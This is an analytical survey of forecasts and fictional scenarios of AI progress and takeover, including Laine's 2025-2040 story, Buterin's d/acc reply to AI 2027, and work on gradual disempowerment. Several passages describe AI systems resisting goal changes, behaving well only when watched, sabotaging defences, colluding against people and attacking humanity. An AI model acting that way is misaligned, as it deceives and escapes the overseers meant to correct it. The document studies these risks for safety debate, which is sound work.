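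These scenarios are much less useful for judging whether AI could take power. In Korinek and Suh's model, the automation frontier advances at a fixed rate whatever anyone does. Jones and Tonetti let automation respond to research, but their machines are capital that firms rent. No one in either model can steal a system, stage a coup or disobey an owner, and an AI preparing to betray its developers would count as productive equipment until it acted. Korinek, Jones and colleagues explicitly leave out catastrophic risks and politics. Slow growth in these models is therefore weak evidence against a takeover, although workers would lose much of their bargaining power if wages collapsed.

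Jones does not find the slow growth reassuring about safety, because an attacker needs to break only one weak link, while people must automate nearly all of them to accelerate growth. His example is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In his slides, he values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of US output per head. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year on reducing such a risk, if the spending worked. He considers $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, easy to justify.

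## Year-by-year stories of gradual and messy change

Year-by-year stories include the elections, spies and office politics that economic models leave out, but their writers have to guess at events nobody can calculate. One of the most detailed is *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, which Rudolf Laine, who blogs as L Rudolf L, published on 17 February 2025. It came out about six weeks before *AI 2027*, so it is an alternative to that story rather than a reply. In Laine's story, AI becomes superhuman at many things by 2030. Most people end up powerless, even though no single system or company takes over and developers learn to control AI systems' goals.

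### Cheap software, 2025 to 2027

Laine expects AI companies to gain most from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, so programming and mathematics change first. By 2026, high-school students in the story build near-copies of Windows in a month, and by 2027 a simple app costs a few dollars to make.

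The rest of the economy changes more slowly. By the end of 2025 AI could do most legal work, but laws in many countries protect lawyers by forbidding it. AI could also handle remote medical appointments, yet only Singapore and Estonia try this at any scale in 2026. Managers don't want smaller departments, so companies cut entry-level hiring rather than make mass layoffs.

Early automation also hinders later systems. Companies first automate office work with rigid sequences of prompts, which people in the story call "Economy 2.0". By the time more independent AI agents arrive in 2027, these sequences already do many of the jobs the agents could have taken over.

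The US and Chinese governments come to treat AI mainly as a national security issue, though neither restricts the free release of models. In late 2027 Anthropic's leaders tell President Trump that their new model, Claude Epic, is AGI. In 2025 most people stopped noticing differences in intelligence between models, so officials can't see why this one matters so much.

### Robots, sinecures and licences, 2028 to 2040

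By 2028 Anthropic has AI systems that are superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research, but self-improvement brings gains slowly. OpenAI turns to household robots and delivers about fifteen thousand in 2029. By then, office workers in rich countries mostly oversee AI systems, attend meetings and approve decisions that the law requires a person to approve. Few of them lose their jobs. Companies are profitable, and those that try mass layoffs face public anger or discover too late that they dismissed someone with essential knowledge. But employers hire almost nobody new, so the young suffer most, along with countries such as India and the Philippines that sell office services abroad.

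When robots begin to threaten manual work in about 2032, the United States passes a law dividing the market for consumer robot services into small territories. Someone in Prescott, Arizona, can count as a small-business owner by taking out a government loan, buying ten plumbing robots and selling their services to the neighbours. The people with the best connections soon hold most of the licences. The EU supports its citizens through a patronage system so complicated that nobody can understand it without AI. China lets living standards stagnate while it builds robots.

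Governments that no longer need workers or soldiers have less reason to look after people, an incentive Laine calls the "intelligence curse". In the scenario, North Korea lets much of its population starve and sterilises nearly everyone else. Afterwards, the Chinese Communist Party commits itself to keeping at least a billion Han Chinese alive, with a decent income and the freedom to have children. The United States topples several brutal governments with almost no effort.

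By 2040 the world's factories produce more than a thousand times as much as in 2025. People still own the machines on paper but no longer understand what they do. AI systems follow instructions, but competition determines which instructions matter, because owners who hold their machines back are outcompeted.

One reader of the story asked why people need to understand the world if their AI systems are fully helpful to them. Another doubted that competition would make owners give up their values, because preserving them would take only a tiny share of a robot economy's resources, so owners could do so indefinitely and still expand. Laine replied that more intelligence makes competition tighter and leaves less room for such preferences, but he also found it plausible that some arrangement would become permanent. A permanent arrangement might be no better for most people, since it would preserve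 the values of the few who own robots in the 2030s.

### What keeps change gradual

The automated researchers in Laine's story run into the shortage of computing power that Erdil and Barnett describe. They write code and prove theorems far faster than people, but they still need experiments that use a lot of computing power. They also aren't vastly better than people at research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. Laine expects the same weakness wherever a task is long and success is hard to define. In the early 2030s of his story, AI is still only about as good as people at such tasks, so humans keep making the strategic decisions in companies and governments.

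Competition also slows any single AI. Between 2025 and 2027, the best freely available models are never more than a year behind those of the leading companies, and a profitable piece of software attracts a hundred imitators. A rogue AI would find that others had already taken the easy money and that cyber defences were strong. One commenter doubted this because a cleverer system can find opportunities that existing ones have missed. Robots also develop slowly because they have to learn from data that other robots collect in real homes and factories.

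The assumption about long tasks is the hardest of these to defend. People learn to plan over months and years within one lifetime, and a commenter asked why AI companies would still have found no way, even an inefficient one, to teach AI this by 2031. Part of the answer in Laine's story is that such training is expensive and its results are hard to judge. But by 2030 his fictional OpenAI has dismissed almost all of its human employees. A handful of people could still set the company's direction, though then it is less clear that human judgement is scarce.

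If AI acquired that judgement early, costly experiments might not keep progress in the story slow. One commenter agreed that experiments would slow automated research but still calculated that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the point the story reaches in 2027 or 2028.

### What the story takes for granted

Laine's most important assumption is that researchers learn to control corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction. In his story, early experiments show models resisting changes to their goals. Researchers then find promising training methods in late 2025 and early 2026, and by 2027 they can decide in advance whether a model will accept such changes. In one experiment, Anthropic alters the internal workings of a model determined to write a sad novel so that it becomes equally determined to write a happy one. Laine doesn't explain why the methods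 work. The blog Astral Codex Ten said the story "assumes alignment will be solved", in a passage preserved on *L Rudolf L*, a page of a wiki about the blog.

One reader found this part of the story plausible, and very important if true, and asked for the reasoning behind it. The reader worried that developers might test a model by telling it that it is free and watching whether it reverts to its earlier behaviour. A clever model would recognise the test, so developers would pick whichever training method produced the best behaviour under observation and learn little about what the model would do otherwise. Other details in the story make the worry more serious. The models' written reasoning becomes harder to read as training continues, and developers accept that they won't know exactly what a model is thinking. Chinese AI also stays obedient, although the State Department refuses to let Anthropic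 share its findings with Chinese companies.

Laine admits more openly that his story relies on luck. By 2030, anyone who knows where to look can get a model that will design a lethal virus, and the world has no quick way to protect itself. No such pandemic occurs, because laboratory work remains difficult, few people want to kill indiscriminately, and AI surveillance is widespread. Laine writes that civilisation is "clearly running a big risk". A reader also noticed that nobody starts a nuclear war, even though North Korea and Iran might see a last chance to act before they fall hopelessly behind.

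Another commenter expected AI companies with robot armies to displace the US government. Laine thought politicians were good at recognising threats to their power, and pointed out that there is one government but several competing companies. He gave reasons for this part of the story, whereas its success with corrigibility rests on little more than the author's decision to include it.

### Kokotajlo and the speed of a robot economy

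In Laine's story, American and Chinese robot factories are spreading across Mars in the late 2030s and are on course to cover the planet by 2055. Daniel Kokotajlo checked this with a short calculation in the comments. Mars has a surface of about 55 million square miles. If the first factories cover one square mile and their area doubles once a year, they cover 2^*n* square miles after *n* years:

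2^25 ≈ 34 million and 2^26 ≈ 67 million.

Twenty-five doublings therefore cover about 60% of the planet, and one more covers the rest. Kokotajlo found a doubling time of about a year easy to believe, because Tesla factories of the 2020s took about a year to build and produced roughly their own weight in material. He considered Laine's estimate reasonable for technology somewhat better than today's.

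But Kokotajlo expected much better technology by 2040. Grass and algae can double in a week or less, and he thought industry designed by superintelligent AI could get closer to that rate. At one doubling a week, 26 doublings take six months. He thought the crux was whether progress would peter out around human level or vastly superhuman AI would invent much better industrial technology.

When a reader complained that AI progress seemed to slow mysteriously around 2030, Laine answered that AI keeps getting more intelligent in his story, but people stop noticing because by then a lack of intelligence is holding almost nothing back. Kokotajlo replied that they disagreed about what superintelligence could do in the real world. Even allowing for bottlenecks, he expected a robot economy that doubles about as fast as grass within a year or two, while he read Laine as keeping doubling times near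 one year for decades.

Robot labour on Earth grows faster in the story than that reading suggests. It rises from the equivalent of 15 billion human workers in 2037 to 4.5 trillion in 2040, a 300-fold increase, which means doubling about every four and a half months. Astral Codex Ten called the story an "extremely slow takeoff", which fits its 2020s much better than its late 2030s. Laine and Kokotajlo still differ greatly, since Kokotajlo expected a doubling time of a week, nearly twenty times shorter, soon after superintelligence.

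The exchange narrowed a general dispute about takeoff to the question of how quickly machines can build more machines, which engineers could investigate. Neither of Kokotajlo's examples settles that question. Grass can copy itself within days, but it grows from air, water and soil, while a robot factory needs refined metals and computer chips. A Tesla factory produces cars, and other companies supply much of what goes into them.

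### Shorter stories of muddling through

Laine also wrote a satire, *Survival Without Dignity*, in which a man wakes in 2045 from a 21-year coma and learns how humanity survived. American courts have classed AI systems trained abroad as immigrants, so the annual cap on work visas keeps most of them out of the economy. Warring swarms of reflective nanobots have shaded the Earth, ending climate change. A superintelligence was about to take the planets apart for building material, but it had learned to obey Californian law, so the US government saved the Earth by paying for holiday homes across the solar system, whose residents could object to any development that spoiled their view.

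The story is satire rather than a forecast, but it makes a fair point that institutions can block a dangerous technology for reasons unrelated to the danger. They can also fail at simple things. Near the end, the man learns that a pandemic in 2035 killed 1.3 billion people because nobody had prepared for one after COVID-19.

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), published a few days after *AI 2027*, keeps most of that scenario's technical assumptions but changes the politics. A trade war causes a depression, and AI companies run short of money. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their factory to stop China from capturing it. Replacements will take more than four years to build. By the end of 2027, AI progress has nearly stopped, which gives campaigners time to seek a treaty limiting chip production. The title is partly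 a joke, since Taiwan loses its independence in the process.

Yitz also changes one technical assumption. In this story, China's best model is slightly better than the country's best human researcher, but thousands of copies think so much alike that together they are worth about ten extremely fast colleagues. They triple the speed of research. A commenter called this assumption very questionable and thought it might be an important crux. The similarity among the copies resembles the crowding around popular ideas that Narayanan and Kapoor describe among human researchers.

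In Yitz's story, AI could still become about a hundred times more efficient even without new chips. If efficiency tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume it does now, developers would reach that limit in about four years. If research went three times as fast, they would reach it in less than a year and a half. The story's long pause therefore depends on these gains slowing down during 2027, and the loss of Taiwan is not enough to explain that slowdown.

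Kokotajlo thought it plausible that a war over Taiwan would delay AGI, but complained that the story ended too soon. He wanted to know what happened in 2028 and 2029, how things would turn out for humanity, and when AGI would arrive. He told Yitz the story was the best response so far to his team's call for alternatives, but didn't meet the standard for a prize. His complaint is fair, because a story that stops during a delay doesn't show whether the delay did any good.

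*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025), prompted by the same call, describes dangers that could arise without superintelligence. The authors wanted to illustrate a plausible future and identify threats to prepare for, and they expected to get details wrong. By the time they republished the story, they had made some of its predictions about robots more cautious. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt, who thought *AI 2027* was "way off", wrote down rival predictions to have the right to gloat at Christmas 2027.

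### Laine's claims for 2025 and 2026

Laine deliberately made his story "extremely specific", so readers can already check parts of it.

| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude 4 in spring 2025 | It did, in May 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 3 arrives in 2025 and disappoints | It arrived in November 2025 to a strong reception |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
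| The United States stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025 | It did so in April and relented in July |
| AI makes Anthropic's staff 60% more productive by mid-2026 | Its engineers reported in 2026 that they were about four times as productive |
| Hiring of new software engineers basically stops in 2026 | Federal Reserve economists estimated that employment was still growing, but more slowly than it would without AI |
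| Technology shares fall near the end of 2026 | Too early to tell in October 2026 |

Laine was right that programming would change early and that companies would hire fewer people before they laid off many, but he exaggerated the speed of some effects. In his story, people and AI write more code in one week of 2026 than the world wrote in all of 2020, a more than 52-fold increase. The GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found only an eight-fold increase among developers using agents. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the study doesn't use 2020 as its baseline or count all new programmers.

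He seems to have underestimated how much AI would help AI companies, although engineers probably overstate their own gains. This is his most interesting miss, because the slow pace of his story depends partly on automated research yielding benefits slowly. It is still weak evidence against his story, because engineers can produce far more code while waiting just as long for experimental results.

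Even if all of Laine's predictions for these two years came true, that would be little evidence that Laine was right and Kokotajlo wrong. Laine has Anthropic's staff working 60% faster in mid-2026, and *AI 2027* has algorithmic progress running 50% faster early that year. These are different measures, but in both stories AI systems are useful assistants that can't yet replace a research team. The stories diverge in 2027 and 2028, when AI systems in *AI 2027* quickly acquire research judgement and Laine's do not.

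Political claims are harder to get right. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked another narrative with dated predictions, the 165-page essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. By May 2026, events had substantially supported his forecasts about technology and infrastructure. The political changes he proposed had mostly not happened or had been reversed, and export controls had loosened. Dubach argues that political decisions follow less predictable processes than trends in computing and energy do. Much of Laine's story after 2030 consists of such decisions, from the licensing of plumbing robots to China's promise to a billion people. His accuracy about Claude 4 is no reason to trust his predictions about them.

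## Scenarios in which defensive technology keeps pace

In Rudolf Laine's story, the world has no quick way to protect itself against an engineered virus and escapes a pandemic by luck. Vitalik Buterin thinks people could build that protection. In *My response to AI 2027*, he challenges the last step of the fast takeover story, in which the leading AI kills almost everyone. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he accepts the scenario's speed for the sake of argument.

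Buterin objects that only one side benefits from that speed. In the story, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers, while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly where they were. Yet by 2029 medicine can cure cancer and even ageing. He doubts that people with such medicine would still be as vulnerable to a new virus as they were in 2025.

Buterin's alternative draws on d/acc, an idea he had set out about a year and a half earlier in *My techno-optimism*. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). The aim is to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves ahead of those that help them cause harm. He prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down the wolves, because a powerful AI could take over a central system that watches everyone for threats and use it as a weapon.

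### Disease

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors. Buterin thinks technologies already under development would make such a complete victory much less likely. Filters, ventilation and UVC lamps, which disable germs with ultraviolet light, reduce the amount of live virus people breathe in. With passive tests, people could learn within hours that they are infected. Sensors could search the environment for unknown genetic sequences, which PCR tests can't do because they copy only known ones. New treatments could strengthen the immune system against many diseases at once.

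Buterin guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission 4-fold, early detection 3-fold and immune support 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut, near the top of his stated range of 10 to 20. The effect on a disease depends on its basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if this number falls below 1. Common estimates for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, are 12 to 18.

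| Measures in place | New infections per case, low estimate for measles | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 18 |
| Cleaner air | 3 | 4.5 |
| Cleaner air and early detection | 1 | 1.5 |
| All three | 0.67 | 1 |

At the high estimate, the three measures bring measles exactly to the threshold, with no margin. Buterin thinks much larger reductions are possible in theory, but his factors are rough guesses.

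Multiplying them also assumes that they work independently, but quarantine and clean air in public buildings prevent many of the same infections. Suppose someone with measles would infect 15 people, 12 in public buildings and 3 at home. If quarantine cuts the public infections from 12 to 2, the total falls to 5, a threefold reduction. If clean air cuts them from 12 to 0.75, the total falls to 3.75, a fourfold reduction. With both measures, public infections almost disappear but the 3 at home remain, so the combined reduction is about fivefold instead of twelvefold. Even with immune support, each case would still infect about two people. Buterin's estimate therefore depends on cleaning the air in homes as well as in offices and schools.

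Even if the measures work, they don't prevent the infections an attacker causes directly. If each case infects *R* others and *R* is below 1, an attack that infects *n* people causes about *n*/(1 − *R*) infections in total. With *R* at 0.67, a million initial infections become about three million. That would be a disaster but far from extinction, which supports Buterin's claim that a virus is an unreliable way to kill everyone. He admits that his measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). He thinks these would be slower and less decisive weapons.

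Installing defenses in time is a bigger problem. In *AI 2027*, the attack comes only about thirty months after superintelligence. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put lamps, sensors and filters in buildings by then. Without AI's help, installation could be slow, as the electrification of factories was, though a filter doesn't require owners to rearrange the building.

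Researchers also have to establish how well the equipment works in ordinary use. Metaculus' *How many cluster-randomized trials will be published before 2027* (2025) concerns far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light intended for occupied rooms. In these trials, researchers assign whole groups or buildings at random. In mid-2025 the median forecast, from only three people, was four or five published trials. If they are right, a government that wanted to refit every building in 2027 would have few field trials to go on.

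### Computer security

Buterin expects perfect security to be achievable in the long run, although he recognises that many security experts consider it a lost cause. He reasons that developers can search their code for flaws before releasing it. Attackers would find many flaws at first if they alone had a superintelligent bug finder, but if everyone had one, developers could run it on each new version and remove the flaws before an attacker saw the program.

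His evidence for this is thin. He shows bugs per thousand lines of code falling, but the figures come from a survey by an AI research tool and assume that programmers use the best security techniques. He also points to the spread of sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it can't expose the rest of the computer. Hardware would need similar improvements, and he wants manufacturers to design critical chips so that others can verify them.

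Buterin expects bugs to survive in unimportant software whose makers would rather add features, and in software where people's intentions are hard to specify. He thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive, but the second might apply to a hospital's computers. They have to accept updates and give staff access in an emergency, so someone has to decide who is authorized to do what. If those rules let in the wrong person, a mathematical proof that the code follows them won't keep that person out.

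He argues more convincingly that secure software should be possible if *AI 2027* is consistent. The scenario has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed, and they would hardly be as powerful as Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagine if they could not write secure code for vital systems. This is a good reason to think such code would be possible, but not that whoever controlled the copies would share it with everyone else. Hospitals and power grids would also have to install it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such institutions to adopt new technology slowly.

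### Persuasion

An AI might persuade people not to build defences, for example by convincing the public that only criminals prepare for an AI attack. To counter this, Buterin proposes a more fragmented internet, in which no single source reaches everyone, and personal AI systems that run on people's own devices and act in their interests. An early example is Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on the user's phone. A better version would give someone facing a superintelligent persuader the help of an analyst only slightly less intelligent than the persuader.

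Buterin accepts that few people would have such help in time. But the decisive events in *AI 2027* happen within one election cycle, so he would start with politicians, officials and key programmers, many of whom already consult several AI systems.

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and he and other readers answered it point by point. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots, and why nobody had built one beforehand. Such an AI would not have required superintelligence, so its absence suggests that developers may neglect a defence even when they could build it, though a single missing product is weak evidence about the future.

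### Three preconditions and a lower bar

Buterin says his defences depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all.
- The leading AI can't hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- It doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He thinks the first could go either way. Some countries have centralised police forces and others have local ones, and governments will probably have to reorganise security for the AI era anyway. They could all buy their systems from one company, such as Palantir, or combine local development with open-source technology.

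The second condition depends on how different the local systems are. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of breaking into each of 20 security zones. If the zones' weaknesses are independent, the chance of breaking into all 20 is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If the zones all run the same software, a single flaw could open every one, and the chance is close to 80%. In that case, dividing control among 20 local governments adds little protection.

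Buterin's goal is to make an attack uncertain enough that an AI in a powerful position won't try it, which is a lower bar than winning a war against a superintelligence. If complete victory is worth 1 to the AI, complete defeat is worth 0, and leaving people alone is worth *w*, then attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of victory is greater than *w*. An AI that already runs most of the economy might put *w* at 0.95, so even a 10% risk of failure would deter it, but an AI that expects its developers to shut it down might put *w* at 0.05 and attack even if it would probably lose.

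Deterrence works best once an AI has enough power to have a lot to lose. Even then, people have to keep improving their defences, or the AI can wait until it is more likely to win.

Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be messier than the strike in his story, which he and his co-authors had kept short and simple. He also accepted that the three conditions might prevent a sudden total victory, but he did not think they would be enough to win the war that followed. Even if France had an unhackable power grid, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

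### Who builds the defences

Most of the critics' replies concern who would build this technology. The AI researcher Abram Demski pointed out that in *AI 2027* all the best AI systems belong to one coalition, and that these systems would build the defences. If a defence threatened the takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Another reader suggested that the systems could sell filters that stop every virus except the one they planned to release.

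Kokotajlo used the same point to answer the charge of inconsistency. He explained that the cures for cancer and ageing arrive quickly because the leading American and Chinese AIs develop them. He imagines these AIs and their companies buying up, joining or crushing their competitors during 2028. That removes the contradiction, but he acknowledged that the race ending does not really describe any of this, so Buterin had reason to ask what had happened to everyone else.

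Tom Davidson, whose work on bottlenecks in AI research supports the possibility of a software explosion, was more hopeful. He suggested that employees could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be a warning sign that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Kokotajlo doubted that the warning would be clear enough for people to act on. He compared it with OpenAI's failure to pursue the best available reforms of its governance, for which outsiders can think of many innocent explanations.

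Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought the comparison was unfair because a company has more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that a company whose staff all distrusted their AI and wanted better defences would be in a different situation, but in his story the leaders trust their AI. He and Finnveden disagree more about how people inside the company would behave than about filters or software.

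### How far behind the defenders can be

Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare a defence against any particular attack. He feared that even a six-month lag would be too long, because the stronger AI might find a plan the defenders had missed. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. At least one would also need an aligned AI, but he expected the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months.

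Davidson replied that a takeover also needs physical infrastructure, which takes years to build, so defenders six months behind might still act in time. That lag matters more when research is faster, and at Agent-4's pace in *AI 2027*, six months equals 25 years of ordinary progress.

This makes it hard for Buterin to accept all of *AI 2027* and still defend his conclusion. He says defence is unrealistic if one developer gets far ahead of everyone else, and an intelligence explosion gives OpenBrain that kind of lead. His argument fits better with a future in which research speeds up less, or in which developers share their advances quickly.

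Having many developers may not be enough either. Demski noted that hundreds of companies might train their systems with similar methods and data, and so produce similar AIs. If these were all misaligned, Finnveden expected them to cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson thought one of them might prefer to betray the others for a reward, since people can make credible promises through their legal institutions. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither enforce nor verify a deal with a superintelligence, which would break it once it no longer needed them. Davidson later conceded that such AIs would become good at making useful deals, while people might well not.

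Buterin's policy conclusions depend less on the details of an attack. He still wants to slow down superintelligent AI, ideally through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He notes that tools for verifying secure chips could also help inspectors enforce the treaty. He opposes racing to build one dominant AI in the hope that it will be benevolent, because nobody could stop it if it turned out to be misaligned. He thinks hostility to open models has become riskier for the same reason.

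Kokotajlo agreed with him about open models and the danger of a single dominant AI, but didn't think armouring the sheep was the answer in every case. He pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because it isn't feasible to give everyone body armour. He thinks superintelligence is a similar case, in which the most powerful systems have to be aligned.

### What Buterin would need for an answer

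Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, with a page on defences people can start building now, a page on where events depart from *AI 2027*, and up to three pages on what happens until about 2035. He predicted that timing would be the difficulty, because 2028 was the earliest anyone in *AI 2027* could build AI analysts that resist persuasion, and by then the leading AI might already be working against anyone who tried.

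Buterin could answer part of this by relying on defences that people can build and test without trusting an advanced AI. Engineers can measure how much a filter removes from the air, and laboratories can run their own tests for unfamiliar viruses. A simple program can check a proof that software follows its specification, even if an untrusted AI wrote both the software and the proof. Ruthenis warned that a superintelligence could exploit bugs in the checker or mislead people about what the proof means. That danger is smaller if people finish the work before superintelligence arrives. The automatic design of new immune treatments and the personal AI analysts are much more exposed to sabotage.

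Buterin's defensive scenario depends on at least one capable AI that is outside the leading coalition and that people have good reason to trust. Eli Lifland suggested that learning to test whether an AI is aligned may matter more than building an aligned one in 2028. Misaligned AIs would need some way to check their own successors and would have to hide it from people, which could be difficult to do for long if they were only slightly superhuman.

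Demski's other objection is that a superintelligence would probably find a better method of killing people than any that humans can imagine. No list of defences can answer this. The objection is a reason not to feel safe after blocking the known methods, but it doesn't show how likely an unknown method is to exist, or how many obstacles it would avoid.

### Two pathways to 2035

Buterin says little about who would pay for defensive technology or why people would install it before an emergency. The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes these social conditions more fully. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts and then wrote its two scenarios for the institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes emerging technologies. Buterin contributed to the d/acc scenario and Anton Korinek to the tool AI scenario. The institute presents both as possible futures by 2035 and as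 starting points for criticism, not as predictions.

In the d/acc pathway, progress comes from many local projects that protect privacy and can withstand shocks. Communities install solar panels and batteries that earn money by selling services to the main electricity grid. During a power failure, these microgrids disconnect at once and supply their own neighbourhoods. Local farms and seed co-operatives add to the food supply without replacing large-scale agriculture. The pathway depends mainly on such projects becoming profitable in normal times, so that their owners don't have to pay for protection alone.

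A reader of the Foresight Institute's launch post agreed that selling services to the grid made sense, but objected that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days of electricity and that container farms under artificial light are inefficient. The pathway also has scientists dividing their careers among universities, prediction markets, open-source work and business, but the reader thought most would rather specialise.

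One problem with the d/acc pathway is that poor communities can't afford the several days of backup power that rich ones can. Unequal protection against disease would be worse, because a virus that keeps spreading in unprotected towns will keep reaching the others. And if most communities used the same AI program to move electricity between the grid, local batteries and electric cars, an attacker might disable all their systems through one flaw, despite their separate power supplies.

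In the tool AI pathway, developers scale up powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own. Many of these systems are narrow, and they deliver much of what people hope to gain from AGI. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. These dividends would address the lost wages in Korinek and Suh's scenarios if the funds owned enough of these assets.

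This pathway requires companies to forgo more independent AI systems even when those would be more profitable. Anthony Aguirre, who contributed to the pathway, heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI. In the institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he proposes changing companies' incentives through legal liability, limits on access, safeguards outside the AI system and international cooperation.

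Nearly all the experts interviewed for the project preferred the tool AI future, at least for the near term. This surprised the reader who commented on the launch post, because only one of 39 people in a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had favoured banning AI agents, though that survey implied a permanent ban. A member of the Foresight team replied that most people saw tool AI as an interim solution that would let society prepare before anyone built AGI. Under that interpretation, the pathway postpones the problem of controlling AGI, and its value depends on how people use the extra time.

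The two pathways could also support each other, a possibility Erkers discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). If developers held back from AGI for several years, communities would have more time to install the defences that Buterin wants. Those defences would also help if one developer broke the agreement.

Metaculus hosts questions about key milestones in both scenarios. A $5,000 prize for the eight best commenters ended in November 2025, but the Foresight Institute says the questions stay open for forecasts until 2030. The results could show whether the world is moving towards either scenario, but they would be much weaker evidence of whether the defences could survive an attack by a superintelligence.

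That is also where the scenarios differ most from Buterin's reply. He assumes that a dangerous superintelligence exists and gives reasons why it might not be able to kill everyone, but he doesn't describe how the defences come into use. Petrini and Erkers describe futures that turn away from the race to AGI. Kokotajlo asked for a harder story, in which companies have already built misaligned AIs that political leaders trust, and the takeover still fails.

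## Slow scenarios that still end in lost human control or concentrated power

People could lose control of their future even if no AI ever launched an attack. Paul Christiano, who expects a continuous takeoff, described one way this might happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first half of the essay starts with machine learning's strength at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to make a city safe. At first, reducing reports may also make the city safer, but a powerful system might more easily reduce them by suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. Companies that measure success by profit could likewise manipulate their customers and regulators. People would notice some of this and choose better measures, until the systems became too complicated for anyone to correct. Many people would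 be getting richer in the meantime, and Christiano thinks there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman doubted that such a halfway state would last. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, he argued, people would use them to build better-aligned ones and to undo harms such as websites that maximise clicks. If people could no longer undo the harm, they would soon lose control almost completely. Christiano had already conceded that the period might be short, because he expected dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before an enormous acceleration in technology. He wrote that if civilisation had been transformed by 2050, what happened in 2048 and 2049 might not matter much to anyone. His story is gradual in that it has no decisive moment, but it need not take decades. His median expectation was that people would align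 AI well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

### Losing influence without misaligned AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people's work and cooperation. That dependence gives those in charge a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

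| System | How it depends on people today | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumers account for about 70% of spending | Machines do the work, and people have less money with which to influence what companies make |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so those that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems create ideas and pass them to one another |
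| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate | AI produces the revenue, runs the offices and guards the government |

Competition drives the change in all three. A company that insists on human supervision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear a rival that has automated its own. People also adjust in advance. A student who expects AI to do most legal work has less reason to train as a lawyer, and the resulting shortage of lawyers gives firms another reason to use AI.

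The evidence is weakest for culture. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, the conversations became part of later training data, and models from other companies can now easily imitate it. But people spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, so the case is better evidence that AI can add to human culture than that culture can continue without people.

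Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may live well but control a shrinking part of the economy. If their savings grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 20%, after twenty years they are about 2.7 times richer, but their savings relative to the size of the economy have fallen to 7% of the starting level. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Wages might have collapsed by then, as they do in Korinek and Suh's scenarios for AGI.

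### How a remedy could weaken people further

An obvious remedy for falling wages is for the state to redistribute income. Kulveit and colleagues think this could move the problem from the economy to the state. The loop might run as follows:

1. AI replaces workers, and more of the national income goes to the companies that own it.
2. Voters elect a government that taxes these companies and pays everyone an income. Most people are as well off as before.
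3. The government now gets most of its money from AI companies, while people who used to fund the state depend on it for their living.
4. Neglecting people becomes cheaper. If the government taxes all income at the same rate and wages make up 60% of income, a 10% fall in wages costs it 6% of its revenue. If wages make up only 5%, the same fall costs it 0.5%.
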